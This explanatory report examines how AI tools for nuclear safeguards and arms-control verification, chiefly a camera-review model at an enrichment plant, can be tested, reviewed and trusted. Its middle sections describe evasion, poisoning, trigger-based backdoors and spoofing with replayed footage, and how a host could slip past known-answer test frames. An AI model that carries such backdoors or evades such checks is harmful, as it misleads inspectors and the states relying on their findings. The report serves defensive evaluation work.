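# Testing AI Systems Before They Are Relied On in Arms Control and Nuclear Verification

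## What verification regimes check, and where AI comes in

A verification regime is the set of declarations, inspections and monitoring that the parties to an agreement use to check that all of them are keeping it. The host is the state or plant operator under inspection, and the inspector is the party that checks the host, such as an international body or another state. Inspectors of nuclear activities now gather far more pictures, measurements and documents than their staff can review, and they have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the sorting. Unlike most users of such software, they have to deal with a host that may want the tool to fail and may be able to make it fail.

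### Three settings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest of these regimes. Its safeguards are measures to verify that nuclear material and facilities stay in peaceful use. Their main legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Each party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, solely to verify that it keeps its obligations under the treaty (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA Director General, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025).

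The host country declares what material it holds and what its plants do. Inspectors then count items, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. The seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happened between visits. North Korea broke that record when it expelled the inspectors in 2009, and within a few years it had restarted work on enrichment and plutonium. Outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, seismic data and airborne traces such as radioactive xenon, according to an article from Georgia Tech.

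Test-ban monitoring also relies on seismic data and airborne traces. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so, but its preparatory commission already runs a network of some 300 stations worldwide. The stations record tremors, sound waves in the sea and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Analysts in Vienna group the signals into events, the great majority of them earthquakes, and send bulletins to the member states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The host here is whichever state the event appears to have come from, and that state may well operate some of the stations that recorded it.

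Two states that both have nuclear weapons can also inspect each other. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons from 2011 until February 2026, each side could make up to 18 visits a year to the other's bases. The visits stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their shape. The parties take turns as host and inspector, and the host has legitimate secrets, so any equipment must satisfy both. The inspector needs confidence that the equipment works as intended and that nobody has altered it, which is called authentication. The host needs confidence that it is safe and leaks nothing, which is called certification.

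A wrong conclusion is harmful whether it misses a violation or alleges one that did not happen. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported no problems, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, partly at the same complex. In August 1997, American officials suspected that a seismic signal came from a Russian nuclear test in the Arctic, but seismologists traced it to an earthquake under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site.

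Safeguards findings go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states that can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025) explains that the Board usually receives reports on states under special scrutiny every quarter. In June 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, which Iran had not credibly explained on technical grounds. In September 2026 the IAEA turned to the UN to hold Iran accountable for failing to comply with its safeguards obligations, according to Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026). A mistaken finding in such a case could bring sanctions, or worse, on an innocent state, and the next finding would carry less weight even if it were correct.

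Inspection tools make two kinds of error. In a miss, or false negative, the tool fails to flag something relevant. In a false alarm, or false positive, it flags something irrelevant.

### What AI does for inspectors

In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, checked over 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of satellite images was 556 in 2017, according to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory study *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), so it has grown about fivefold since then.

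Camera review is the clearest case for automation. According to the IAEA, cameras stand in for inspectors during long operations such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei write in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* that most sites have several camera systems running around the clock, and that someone has to review the pictures to confirm that nobody had undeclared access to the material. A neural network trained on enough labelled pictures can mark the few that show movement. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized such software at seven facilities in Canada. Authorization is the agency's quality procedure for accepting equipment or software for safeguards use.

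The basic operation with satellite images is change detection. Software compares two pictures of the same site, pixel by pixel or object by object, and marks differences, such as a new building missing from the host's declaration. Analysts also look for signs of activity, such as vapour from cooling towers. Satellite constellations now observe the Earth almost continuously, and Jingjie He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, sees processing all those data as the remaining challenge.

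The IAEA has a system that continually collects news, scientific papers and other open sources from the web for analysts to review and tag. Parada and colleagues describe a prototype that ranked new documents by likely relevance and sorted them by the stage of the nuclear fuel cycle they concern. The IAEA has also introduced software to read declarations that still arrive on paper.

Signals and process data are less familiar. In test-ban monitoring, algorithms help separate signals from noise at each station and work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Process data are a plant's own readings of weights, flows, pressures and radiation. An inspector can use them to estimate whether the uranium that went in matches the uranium that came out, and an algorithm can search them for patterns that do not fit the operation the host declared.

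The IAEA's fullest public account of how far it will trust AI output comes from a January 2025 workshop in Vienna, where its staff met 30 outside experts. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the IAEA's summary of the workshop, says AI already helps to find and prioritize relevant open-source information and to review surveillance footage, but "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". A safeguards conclusion is the IAEA's yearly finding on a state, for example that it saw no sign of declared nuclear material being diverted from peaceful use. Participants also called for human control of the findings, quality checks on AI output throughout a tool's life, and internal benchmarks to measure how well models read satellite images under safeguards conditions. A disclaimer attributes these views to the participants, so the text is not binding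 policy, but two IAEA directors signed the introduction, which promises that the workshop's insights will inform the safeguards department's internal AI policies and guidelines.

Judging by later statements, the limits from January 2025 appear to stand. Grossi told the IAEA's first symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025 that "AI still needs a human to make sure it is right", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* for the safeguards symposium of November 2026 listed AI deployment and "lifecycle management of AI tools" among its topics. The second is a concern for an organisation that expects to run these tools for years. Xinhua's account of the opening remarks by Massimo Aparo, the head of the Department of Safeguards, covers resilience, plant design and inspectors' equipment but does not mention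 AI.

### A camera at an enrichment plant

An AI tool could pick out frames from surveillance cameras at a uranium enrichment plant for an inspector to look at. Such a plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium to a few per cent for reactor fuel or to around 90 per cent for a bomb. The uranium enters and leaves in large steel cylinders, and the host declares when it will move them. The tool would flag any frame that shows a cylinder moving at an undeclared time.

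Suppose the cameras deliver a million frames, about what ten cameras produce in a year if each takes a picture every five minutes, and ten of those frames are relevant. The tool flags 99 per cent of relevant frames and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. The inspector should expect 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 true flags and 0.01 × 999,990, or about 10,000, false ones. Roughly one flag in a thousand is real. Both of the tool's error rates are low, but false alarms far outnumber true flags because the base rate, the share of relevant frames among all frames, is much lower still.

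The tool is very useful for narrowing down what an inspector has to review. At two seconds a frame, a person would need more than 550 hours to look through the million frames but less than six to look through the flagged ones. A flag alone, however, provides almost no grounds for an accusation. The tool would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 100,000 frames for even half of its flags to be real. These figures support the IAEA's division of labour, in which software directs inspectors' attention and a human decides what the picture shows.

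It offers no protection against misses. If the host makes the tool overlook all ten relevant frames, the inspector receives about 10,000 flags instead of 10,010. If the false alarms are independent, their number typically varies by about a hundred in either direction by chance, so the flagged frames would not look unusual. An inspector who spot-checked 10,000 random unflagged frames would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of the ten relevant ones.

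### Why ordinary product testing falls short

The maker of an ordinary product tests it on a sample of the conditions it will meet, so the error rate in testing predicts the error rate in use. That prediction is unreliable in verification because the host can choose when and how to deceive, real violations are rare, and the result has to convince other states.

A detection rate of 99 per cent is an average over the test pictures. A host with something to hide has no reason to act under average conditions. It can look for the conditions in which the tool does badly, or create them. The usual names for such attacks go by what the attacker changes:

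- In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that an unaltered model gives the wrong answer. At the enrichment plant, the host might change a cylinder's appearance so that the tool takes it for something else.
- Poisoning is the corruption of training data, so that the resulting model errs as the attacker wishes. If the tool learned from footage of the host's own plant, the host had some say in what it learned to treat as routine.
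- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The camera tool would pass every normal test, and would ignore a cylinder only when, say, a particular marking was in view.
- Spoofing leaves the model alone and feeds the monitoring system false data that look genuine, such as old footage of an empty hall in place of the live picture.

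If any of these deceptions succeeds, the record looks complete. Disabling a camera is cruder, because the inspector knows there is a gap and can ask about it. The motive to falsify pictures does not depend on AI. Parada and colleagues recall that a Swedish state agency once hid a government organisation's headquarters on aerial photographs by laying trees and fields over the buildings. They expect that states could use AI to forge satellite images, to conceal their own activities or to incriminate someone else.

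A host can alter what a camera sees because it always controls its own building. Planting a backdoor is harder because it requires access to the model or its supply chain. But hosts do have some involvement with the equipment. The IAEA reported that in the year to June 2025, state and regional safeguards authorities supplied surveillance cameras for joint use and helped develop software for reviewing data. This cooperation saves money and is mostly innocent, but it is one reason the IAEA has its equipment independently checked for weaknesses.

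The rarity of violations also makes it hard to measure how often the camera tool misses an undeclared cylinder, because the test requires pictures of undeclared cylinders and hardly any exist. Parada and colleagues give several reasons for the same shortage in satellite imagery: there are few historical examples, some images are too sensitive to share, a state could take many routes to a weapon, and experts must label each picture by hand. Small test sets are weak evidence, since a tool that catches only 80 per cent of relevant frames would still catch ten out of ten about one time in nine. Developers can stage violations or generate artificial ones, but the score then depends on how closely these match the behaviour of a real violator, who will try to do something different.

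Unlike a company that buys inspection software for its own use, the IAEA has to persuade the governments on its Board, some of them friendly to the accused state, while that state disputes every step. A score from a model that nobody can fully explain is weak evidence in such a dispute, and much of the underlying data is confidential. The IAEA already withholds judgement where it cannot support one. In mid-2025, 13 states still had an early form of agreement for countries with little nuclear material, which suspends the IAEA's right to verify on site. The IAEA no longer draws a safeguards conclusion for those states.

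A flagged frame can get past this obstacle because delegates can look at the cylinder in the picture themselves, without relying on the tool. A finding that nothing improper happened is far more common and harder to defend. When the IAEA reaches that conclusion about the enrichment plant, it relies partly on hundreds of thousands of frames that no person has looked at, because the tool did not flag them. Even if an inspector wrote every word of the conclusion, its reliability depends on how often the tool misses evidence when the host is trying to make it do so.

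## How inspection equipment is reviewed before use

The IAEA reviews its cameras, seals and detectors for weaknesses before inspectors rely on them, and any AI tool for camera footage has to fit into that procedure. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a 2017 paper by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, follows safeguards equipment from the first list of requirements to disposal and covers who could tamper with it at each stage. Sandia, an American institution, both develops safeguards systems and assesses their vulnerabilities. The paper lists generic risks, not flaws in particular IAEA devices.

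### The life of a device

A safeguards camera is harder to protect from tampering than most electronic equipment. Owners can usually control who reaches their equipment once it is in use, but a safeguards camera operates in the host's building. It is also easy to single out for tampering before it is installed, since few customers buy such equipment and anyone who sees the order can guess where it is going.

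Opportunities to tamper with a device begin when its requirements are written. An insider could request a function that makes a later attack easier, such as a wireless connection the device does not need, or an intruder could alter the stored document. Haddal and colleagues therefore want designers to specify what a device must not have as well as what it must. Disabling an unwanted feature in software is a weak remedy because someone else can enable it again. During design, an employee or an intruder on the developer's network could change the plans. Manufacture involves more companies, any of which could supply a compromised part or piece of code.

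Trials in working nuclear facilities show the IAEA whether prototypes are usable and whether they disturb the operator. As the design matures, it undergoes a vulnerability review, an independent search for weaknesses. The reviewers work through a different member state support programme from the one developing the device. Governments use these programmes to give the IAEA money, equipment and expertise, and there were 22 of them in January 2022, according to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*. For example, if an American laboratory built a camera under the US programme, a German team could review it under Germany's.

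This arrangement prevents developers from reviewing their own work. It also helps persuade other governments, which need not rely on one state for both the device and its evaluation. The drawback is that the reviewers learn how to defeat the device. Brazil and Japan have support programmes and also have enrichment plants under safeguards, so a reviewer's government may itself host inspections.

A review covers only the version the reviewers examined. Later changes can introduce new weaknesses, so Haddal and colleagues recommend another review after any modification and before the device goes into use.

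Authorization is broader. The IAEA verifies that the equipment meets users' requirements and establishes how it performs. It also checks that vulnerability, data security, usability and expected reliability have been assessed, that the user documentation is ready, and that any training needs have been identified and met. This often takes several years, during which attackers' methods improve. Authorization can be partial. In 2021 the IAEA authorized new camera-review software for use at its headquarters while continuing to test it for inspectors' portable computers, according to the IAEA programme.

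Testing comes before the review in the Sandia diagram, but the IAEA also tests every system at headquarters before installing it at a plant. For equipment that runs unattended, this test typically lasts 90 days, the usual interval between inspectors' visits. It catches parts that fail early, wrong settings and manufacturing defects while staff can still easily get to the device. It is a poor test for sabotage because a hidden function could stay inactive for 90 days, and the clean result would make the IAEA more confident in a compromised device.

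During delivery, someone could intercept the equipment at customs or replace the software on the supplier's network. The usual defence for software is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The recipient gets the correct fingerprint by a separate route, such as the telephone, and compares it with the fingerprint of the file that arrived.

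Haddal and colleagues think a device is probably best defended while it is in use. But by then an attacker knows whose device it is and can gain access through maintenance, updates and repairs at the vendor. After the device is retired, an adversary can still study its seals and settings and perhaps learn whether anyone noticed an earlier attack.

### Reviews after authorization

The authorization procedure that the Sandia paper cites dates from May 2015. More recent IAEA job descriptions show that reviews continue after equipment enters service. The IAEA's *Systems Security Engineer (SGTS)(P3)* (2026), a post advertised early this year, includes carrying out periodic vulnerability reviews and helping to run an in-house Vulnerability Review Laboratory. Another IAEA vacancy includes assessing equipment already deployed, such as enclosures and sealing systems.

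Under the IAEA's *Equipment Specialist* job description, the specialist both leads the development of new equipment and organizes vulnerability reviews, some of them with outside experts and manufacturers. Developers know their device best, so it makes sense to involve them, but they also have a stake in the result. The description sets out what the IAEA wants its staff to do, but it doesn't show how often the reviews take place or how thorough they are.

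Acting on a review can take years. In 2020, assessors under the US support programme finished examining a feature that monitors the cables of some surveillance cameras. At the start of 2022, the IAEA had not yet evaluated the results, and it expected to add the corresponding functions to its review software by mid-2023.

### What assessors found in seals

The largest published set of results concerns tamper-indicating seals, which show whether someone has opened a container or an equipment cabinet. Roger Johnston led a team that assessed them at two American national laboratories, first Los Alamos and later Argonne. To defeat a seal, the team had to open and reseal it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without leaving signs that an inspector would notice.

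The studies covered more seals over time. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* covered 94, and Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco's *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) analysed 198. The total reached 244 in Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*. About 46 of those designs (19 per cent) played a role in nuclear safeguards.

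The team defeated all the seals it studied. At one stage of the work, defeating a seal took from three seconds to two hours, and four minutes on average, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added less than one second, on average, to the time needed to defeat it. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) also reported defeating at least 20 seals then in nuclear use somewhere in the world. They used simple tools, and often found electronic seals easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones.

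These figures come from practised people in a laboratory. At a plant, an attacker may have only one attempt and may have to avoid being seen. The results are also about twenty years old, so they don't show how well the IAEA's present seals work. They are better evidence about human judgement. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, Johnston (2006) observed that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat. A supplier's confidence in an AI tool also deserves caution.

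*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) argues that a seal cannot "pass" a vulnerability assessment, because the purpose is to find weaknesses and remedies. In Johnston's view, an assessment that finds no weaknesses is worthless and should be repeated. This follows from his belief that every device has many flaws, and his record with seals supports him.

Johnston found it most useful to assess a seal for a specific user and purpose, preferably during design. Clients more often came to him when the seal was in production or ready for it, which was usually too late to change anything. His team included an artist and a former car-body repairman as well as physicists, because finding an attack takes a kind of ingenuity that designers may lack. The assessors also talked to junior staff to learn how people really used a device. Sponsors rarely paid for the last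 steps, which were to perfect the attacks and rigorously test both the attacks and the countermeasures. Johnston wanted the findings to reach senior managers unedited. He reported that simple, inexpensive changes could nearly always make a seal much better at revealing tampering.

Treaty monitoring makes the assessor's task harder because the potential cheat is the host, which owns the building and has the resources of a state. In ordinary security, as Johnston and colleagues point out, the defender owns the building and the attacker has limited means. In some cases treaty inspectors are only allowed to watch while the facility's staff attach or remove the seals. An assessment that assumes a lone thief would therefore set too low a standard for the camera at the enrichment plant.

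### When the device contains a trained model

A reviewer can take a conventional camera apart and read its code. A trained model's behaviour also depends on a very large set of numerical values set during training, which nobody can read as instructions. The reviewer therefore has to examine where those values came from, which for the camera tool means the footage, the labels people gave it, and any existing model the developers started from.

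According to the IAEA programme, the agency's staff have to label recorded safeguards images by hand at headquarters because the footage is confidential. This keeps outsiders away from the labels, but the images still come from the hosts' buildings.

Models trained outside the IAEA are harder to check. Participants in the IAEA's January 2025 workshop noted that pretrained models that handle several kinds of data, such as pictures and text, can give useful results with very few labelled examples. They suggested exploring these models to detect unexpected movements in surveillance footage. This would save a lot of labelling, but the IAEA would depend on training data it did not choose and may never see. The participants also thought smaller, more transparent models were still worthwhile for some tasks, and these would be easier to review.

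*Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020) catalogues attacks that a reviewer might look for. It was written at Idaho National Laboratory and concerns nuclear security, the protection of material and plants against theft and sabotage. The attacks include poisoning, evasion, backdoors, direct manipulation of a model, and theft of information about the model, which helps an attacker prepare the others. In one example, a face-recognition program works well except when an intruder wears a small sticker, which makes it identify the intruder as an employee.

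An attacker can reach an AI system at a nuclear facility by five routes: wired networks, wireless links, portable media such as USB drives, insiders, and the supply chain. In safeguards, many more people could be insiders, because the plant's whole staff may be working for the adversary.

Eggers and Sample also considered what such attacks could do. An attack on a system that accounts for nuclear material could hide the removal of some of it. An attack on an intrusion detector could stop it from raising alarms, or make it raise so many that guards overlook the real one. Triggering too many alerts would also work against the camera tool, because an inspector would have to watch all the footage if the tool flagged nearly every frame.

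The catalogue is a checklist and contains no experiments. Eggers and Sample found no studies that ranked the risks. They judged that such attacks were already possible but could be much less likely than simpler ones, and they expected more of them within three to ten years (2023 to 2030). They also thought that ordinary data security would prevent most of the less direct attacks, though this is less reassuring in a building that the host controls.

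The usual 90-day test reveals little about a model's errors. With ten relevant frames a year at the enrichment plant, 90 days of real footage would contain two or three. Footage from IAEA headquarters would contain none unless testers supplied them. The test can show that the software keeps running, but measuring how often it misses relevant frames requires a separate set of pictures with known answers.

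### Retraining and checks between reviews

Retraining changes how a tool behaves even if the camera and the rest of the software stay the same. If Haddal and colleagues are right that any modification calls for another vulnerability review, then every retraining calls for one too. The IAEA has a tool for retraining its camera models and will have good reasons to use it, such as a change in a plant's lighting or a new type of cylinder.

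Reviewing every retrained model would take a lot of work. If the IAEA retrained a separate model every year for each of the seven Canadian facilities with authorized software, it would need seven reviews a year. Without those reviews, a poisoned model could enter service because its predecessor had passed. The summary of the IAEA workshop contains no rule on when a retrained model needs a new review.

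A compromise seems possible in which independent reviewers examine the camera, the software and the retraining procedure in full, including who may add pictures, who approves the labels and how to restore an earlier version. Each retrained model would then get a shorter check, in which staff run the old and new models on the same pictures and look into every case where the answers differ. A change of starting model or a new source of training data would require another full review. The hash would show that the model at the plant is the one that passed the check, but not whether the model works well.

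The shorter check cannot reveal a backdoor unless the pictures include its trigger. This limitation matters if the host supplied some of the new footage. Tests that look for hidden functions inside a model could reduce the risk of missing a backdoor.

Problems could also arise between reviews. In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust*, Schanfein and Rynes (2022) were concerned that an adversary could manipulate data in transit from remote AI systems to the IAEA. They proposed a simple programming method that tests an algorithm's decision-making to verify that it works properly and provides trustworthy data. They meant it as a blueprint for designers and users to keep validating the data over time.

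One such check for the camera tool would be to mix in frames with known answers and see whether the tool still flags them. If someone had altered the model so that it missed 5 per cent of the cylinders it used to catch, and the misses were independent, the chance that 100 test frames would expose the change is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent.

The check is best suited to finding faults and crude tampering, because a careful attacker could get round it. A model with a backdoor would flag every test frame that lacked the trigger, so using more of these frames would not expose it. The check would also miss old footage played into the camera system, because the model itself would still work perfectly. The host must be unable to recognize the test frames, or it could make the tool work correctly on those alone.

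### How long a review stays valid

A review can also go out of date even if the device has not changed, because attackers learn new methods. The problem is greater for equipment that stays in service for many years. Haddal and colleagues warned that safeguards equipment takes so long to reach the field that its built-in security may not meet the threats of five to ten years later. In 2022 the IAEA did not expect to replace its current generation of surveillance cameras until after 2028. Its programme for that year listed a need for a better way to evaluate the weaknesses of unattended systems as technology advances.

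AI that searches software for flaws makes old reviews even less reliable. Whether reviewers find a flaw depends partly on their time and tools, so a host that can search the same code with a capable model may find one that a small team missed in a few weeks. The IAEA can run such searches too, with the advantage that it holds the source code for at least some of its software. It would make sense to repeat the search after each modification and whenever the tools improve markedly.

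However, faster searches help an inspector only if reviews and repairs can keep up, and repairs are a bottleneck. A correction to the software is a modification, so it needs another review, and if the equipment has no remote connection, someone has to travel to the plant to install it. Until then, the IAEA's device would remain in the host's building with a known flaw.

No search can prove that a device has no flaws left. If a device has 20 flaws and reviewers have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one, they will find all 20 about one time in eight. In practice nobody knows the number of flaws or the chance of finding each one, so nobody can use a clean review to calculate the probability that the device is secure. The review's value depends on who searched, for how long, with what access and against what kind of adversary.

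Outsiders can rarely judge any of this, because most results are confidential. The secrecy is justified, since a detailed report would help a host to cheat. But a government that doubts a finding about the enrichment plant has to trust a review it cannot read. Johnston thought secrecy does not work as a long-term security strategy, and that defenders must assume the adversary knows their hardware.

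His team published how many seals it had defeated and how quickly, which suggests a partial answer. The IAEA could publish the date of each review, the support programme behind it and the number of serious findings still open, without describing the findings themselves. Board delegates could then at least see whether the camera tool had been reviewed since its latest retraining.

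## Reliability tests on real and synthetic data

A reliability test measures how often a tool is right on data whose answers the testers already know. The camera tool needs one even after a clean vulnerability review, because software with no security flaws can still fail to recognize a cylinder. In the usual method, called a held-out test, developers set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and score the finished model on the part they set aside.

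### Why held-out tests weaken here

A model's score on held-out data predicts its performance in use if those data resemble what it will analyze, and if nobody has used the held-out data to improve it. Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, a paper from four American national laboratories, explain that both conditions are hard to meet in nuclear verification because data are sparse, the events of interest are rare, and the gaps in the data are often not random.

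Secrecy keeps many pictures out of developers' reach. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall add two other reasons for gaps in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*: some old files are no longer readable, and some technologies a secret programme might use have never been common, so no pictures of them exist. The pictures developers can get are mostly ones that somebody was willing to publish. A random test sample of these pictures has the same gaps as the whole collection, so developers can't tell from a high score that anything is missing.

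The second condition fails through leakage, when information from the test data gets into development. In the simplest case, the same picture or a near copy is in both the training and test data. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces long runs of almost identical frames. If developers split them at random, neighbouring frames end up in both sets, and the model can score well by memorising the training frames. Holding out all the images from one camera, period or plant for testing is safer.

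Data leakage is a common mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists surveys that found it, and by May 2024 the list covered 648 papers in 30 fields. One survey examined 17 papers on satellite imaging and found overlap or dependence between training and test data in all of them. The list leaves out fields where nobody has looked for leakage or where none was found, so it does not give an error rate for machine learning as a whole.

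Leakage is harder to rule out when developers start from a model that someone else trained. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that a pretrained model was about 14 percentage points more accurate on test images that had near-identical copies in its training data than on images that had none. Testers can rarely make this comparison, because the developers of large image-and-text models tend not to disclose all their training data. Confidential footage from inside an enrichment plant is unlikely to be in such a model's training data, but published photographs of cylinders may well be.

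Developers can also leak information without copying any data, by checking the test score, changing the model and testing again. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured this effect on 2,047 datasets using the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Picking the best of several models by their test results raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average, and picking the best of ten random starting points raised it by 0.045. At that rate, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 would appear to have about 0.94. The effect of picking among starting points disappeared in datasets of 5,000 rows, so the small datasets typical of safeguards are the most at risk. Roth tested only tables of numbers, and the effects may be larger or smaller for images.

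The remedy is to use the held-out data only once. This is hard for a team with a few hundred real pictures, and Anderson and colleagues say a shortage of data often leads developers to evaluate on the same data repeatedly. An independent body that kept the test pictures and ran the test itself would remove the temptation.

### How many cases a low miss rate requires

Even a perfect score on a clean test leaves some doubt about the miss rate. Suppose the camera tool misses a share p of relevant frames. The chance that it catches all of n independent relevant frames is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional upper bound on p, with 95 per cent confidence, is the value at which such a perfect score would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

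(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because ln 0.05 is nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact form for small medical trials, where a treatment that harmed none of ten patients may still be dangerous. They repeat an older warning that a diagnostic test with no false negatives in a small sample can create unreasonable optimism.

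The tool must catch 299 relevant frames without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1 per cent. If it misses one frame, the first test needs 473 relevant frames instead of 299. Irrelevant frames do not count towards these totals.

The number of test cases required also grows with the number of claims. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same formula to software that reads documents, as the IAEA must do with paper declarations. The simplest way to be 95 per cent confident about several kinds of critical error at once is to divide the remaining 5 per cent among them. With five kinds of error and a limit of 0.1 per cent on each, every kind would need about 4,600 test cases without an error.

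At ten relevant frames a year, the enrichment plant would take 30 years to supply 300. The IAEA could stage cylinder movements instead, but the formula assumes that the cases are independent. If 300 frames come from ten staged movements, and the tool tends to catch or miss a whole movement, the test provides little more evidence than ten independent cases would, and the bound for ten is 26 per cent.

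Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much people should revise their beliefs when a test finds no failures. She writes about tests for harmful output from AI models, but the same mathematics applies to misses. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent would get through 520 cases without a miss 59 per cent of the time, and one with half that miss rate would do so 77 per cent of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart. A test of that size is quite informative about faults as common as 1 per cent, however, and Kaur objects to critics who treat such tests as close to worthless.

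### Synthetic cylinders

Because real pictures are scarce, a team at Sandia made artificial ones. *A Large Safeguards-informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset For Computer Vision Research And Development* (Gastelum, Shead and Rushdi, 2021) describes the plan for a set of labelled images of the cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The resulting dataset, Limbo, contains about a million synthetic images and is open to researchers. The images show the 30B cylinder, which carries uranium enriched to at most 5 per cent, and several larger 48-type designs for natural and depleted uranium. Enrichment plants use both kinds, so Limbo is close to the camera tool's task.

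The team rendered the pictures from three-dimensional computer models and varied the lighting, camera position, paint and rust. Because the software places each cylinder, it labels every picture without error. The team trained image models only on synthetic pictures, tested them on real ones, and examined which parts of a picture had influenced the models' answers. They then rendered new pictures to correct the faults they found.

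They reported precision, the share of flagged pictures that show a cylinder, and recall, the share of cylinder pictures that the model flags. The miss rate is 100 per cent minus recall. To check that training had worked, they first tested the models on more synthetic pictures. Models trained to detect 48-type cylinders had precision above 87 per cent and recall above 85 per cent.

Cylinders were much harder to detect in real pictures. Ten models trained to find 30B cylinders, with empty backgrounds as counterexamples, averaged a precision of about 28 per cent and a recall of about 50 per cent. When the team used barrels, propane tanks and similar objects as counterexamples, precision rose to about 58 per cent but recall fell to about 35 per cent. The models raised fewer false alarms but missed about 65 per cent of the cylinders, up from about half. An inspector who can look through thousands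 of false alarms in a few hours would probably accept more of them in order to miss fewer cylinders.

Gastelum and colleagues were testing the pictures more than the models, so they did not try to maximize performance. They counted any score above 0.5 as a cylinder, and a lower threshold would have caught more cylinders but raised more false alarms. The synthetic and real tests also used different cylinders, so the drop in performance between them is only a rough measure of the effect of synthetic training. Another type of model, which draws a box around each object it finds, had clearly higher recall on real pictures. But the team counted a box as correct regardless of its position, so a model could get credit for boxing a person if a cylinder stood elsewhere in the scene.

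The small number of real test images limits how low a miss rate testing can demonstrate, even for a perfect model. Limbo's *Reference* collection has 482 real images, of which 137 show a cylinder or its protective outer packaging. *Reference 2* adds 88 images, 86 of them with cylinders. A model that detected all 223 would have shown a miss rate below about 1.3 per cent. Only 84 of the images show a bare 30B cylinder, the kind that holds enriched uranium, and for those the bound would be 3.5 per cent. The million synthetic images cannot lower these bounds, because results on them do not show how a model performs on real images.

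### What the models had learned

In *But it Looks so Real!*, Gastelum, Shead and Marshall set out four observations from this work and from an earlier experiment.

The earlier experiment tested how backgrounds affect models trained to recognize remote manipulator arms, which workers use to handle radioactive material from a distance. The team placed the same synthetic arms in front of different randomly chosen scenes, so the background carried no information about whether an arm was there and should not have affected accuracy. Accuracy still fell when ordinary photographs of industrial sites replaced panoramic ones, and fell further with plain colours or random texture. The panoramas had also supplied the lighting on the arms, so replacing them may have broken a match between arm and background that the models relied on.

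Distractors, which are irrelevant objects that look somewhat like the target, also mattered. Models trained only on cylinders and empty scenes classified almost any cylindrical object as a uranium container. Adding synthetic barrels and paint cans to the counterexamples corrected much of this. The team then found that the models often labelled people as containers, because people appeared in the real pictures but in none of the synthetic ones. The researchers added synthetic people, but they point out that nobody can supply an example of every possible distractor.

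The third problem was how the cylinders were arranged. Plants often store them in rows, and in real pictures of rows the models based their answers on the first few cylinders and ignored the partly hidden ones behind. Training on rows improved the results, but ignoring any cylinders would still be a problem for the camera tool, because the one that moves could be at the back.

Their last and most general observation is that the models were learning the wrong features. People easily recognized the synthetic cylinders and often mistook the pictures for photographs, yet models trained on these pictures did worse on real images. The models must therefore have used details that people overlook or ignore.

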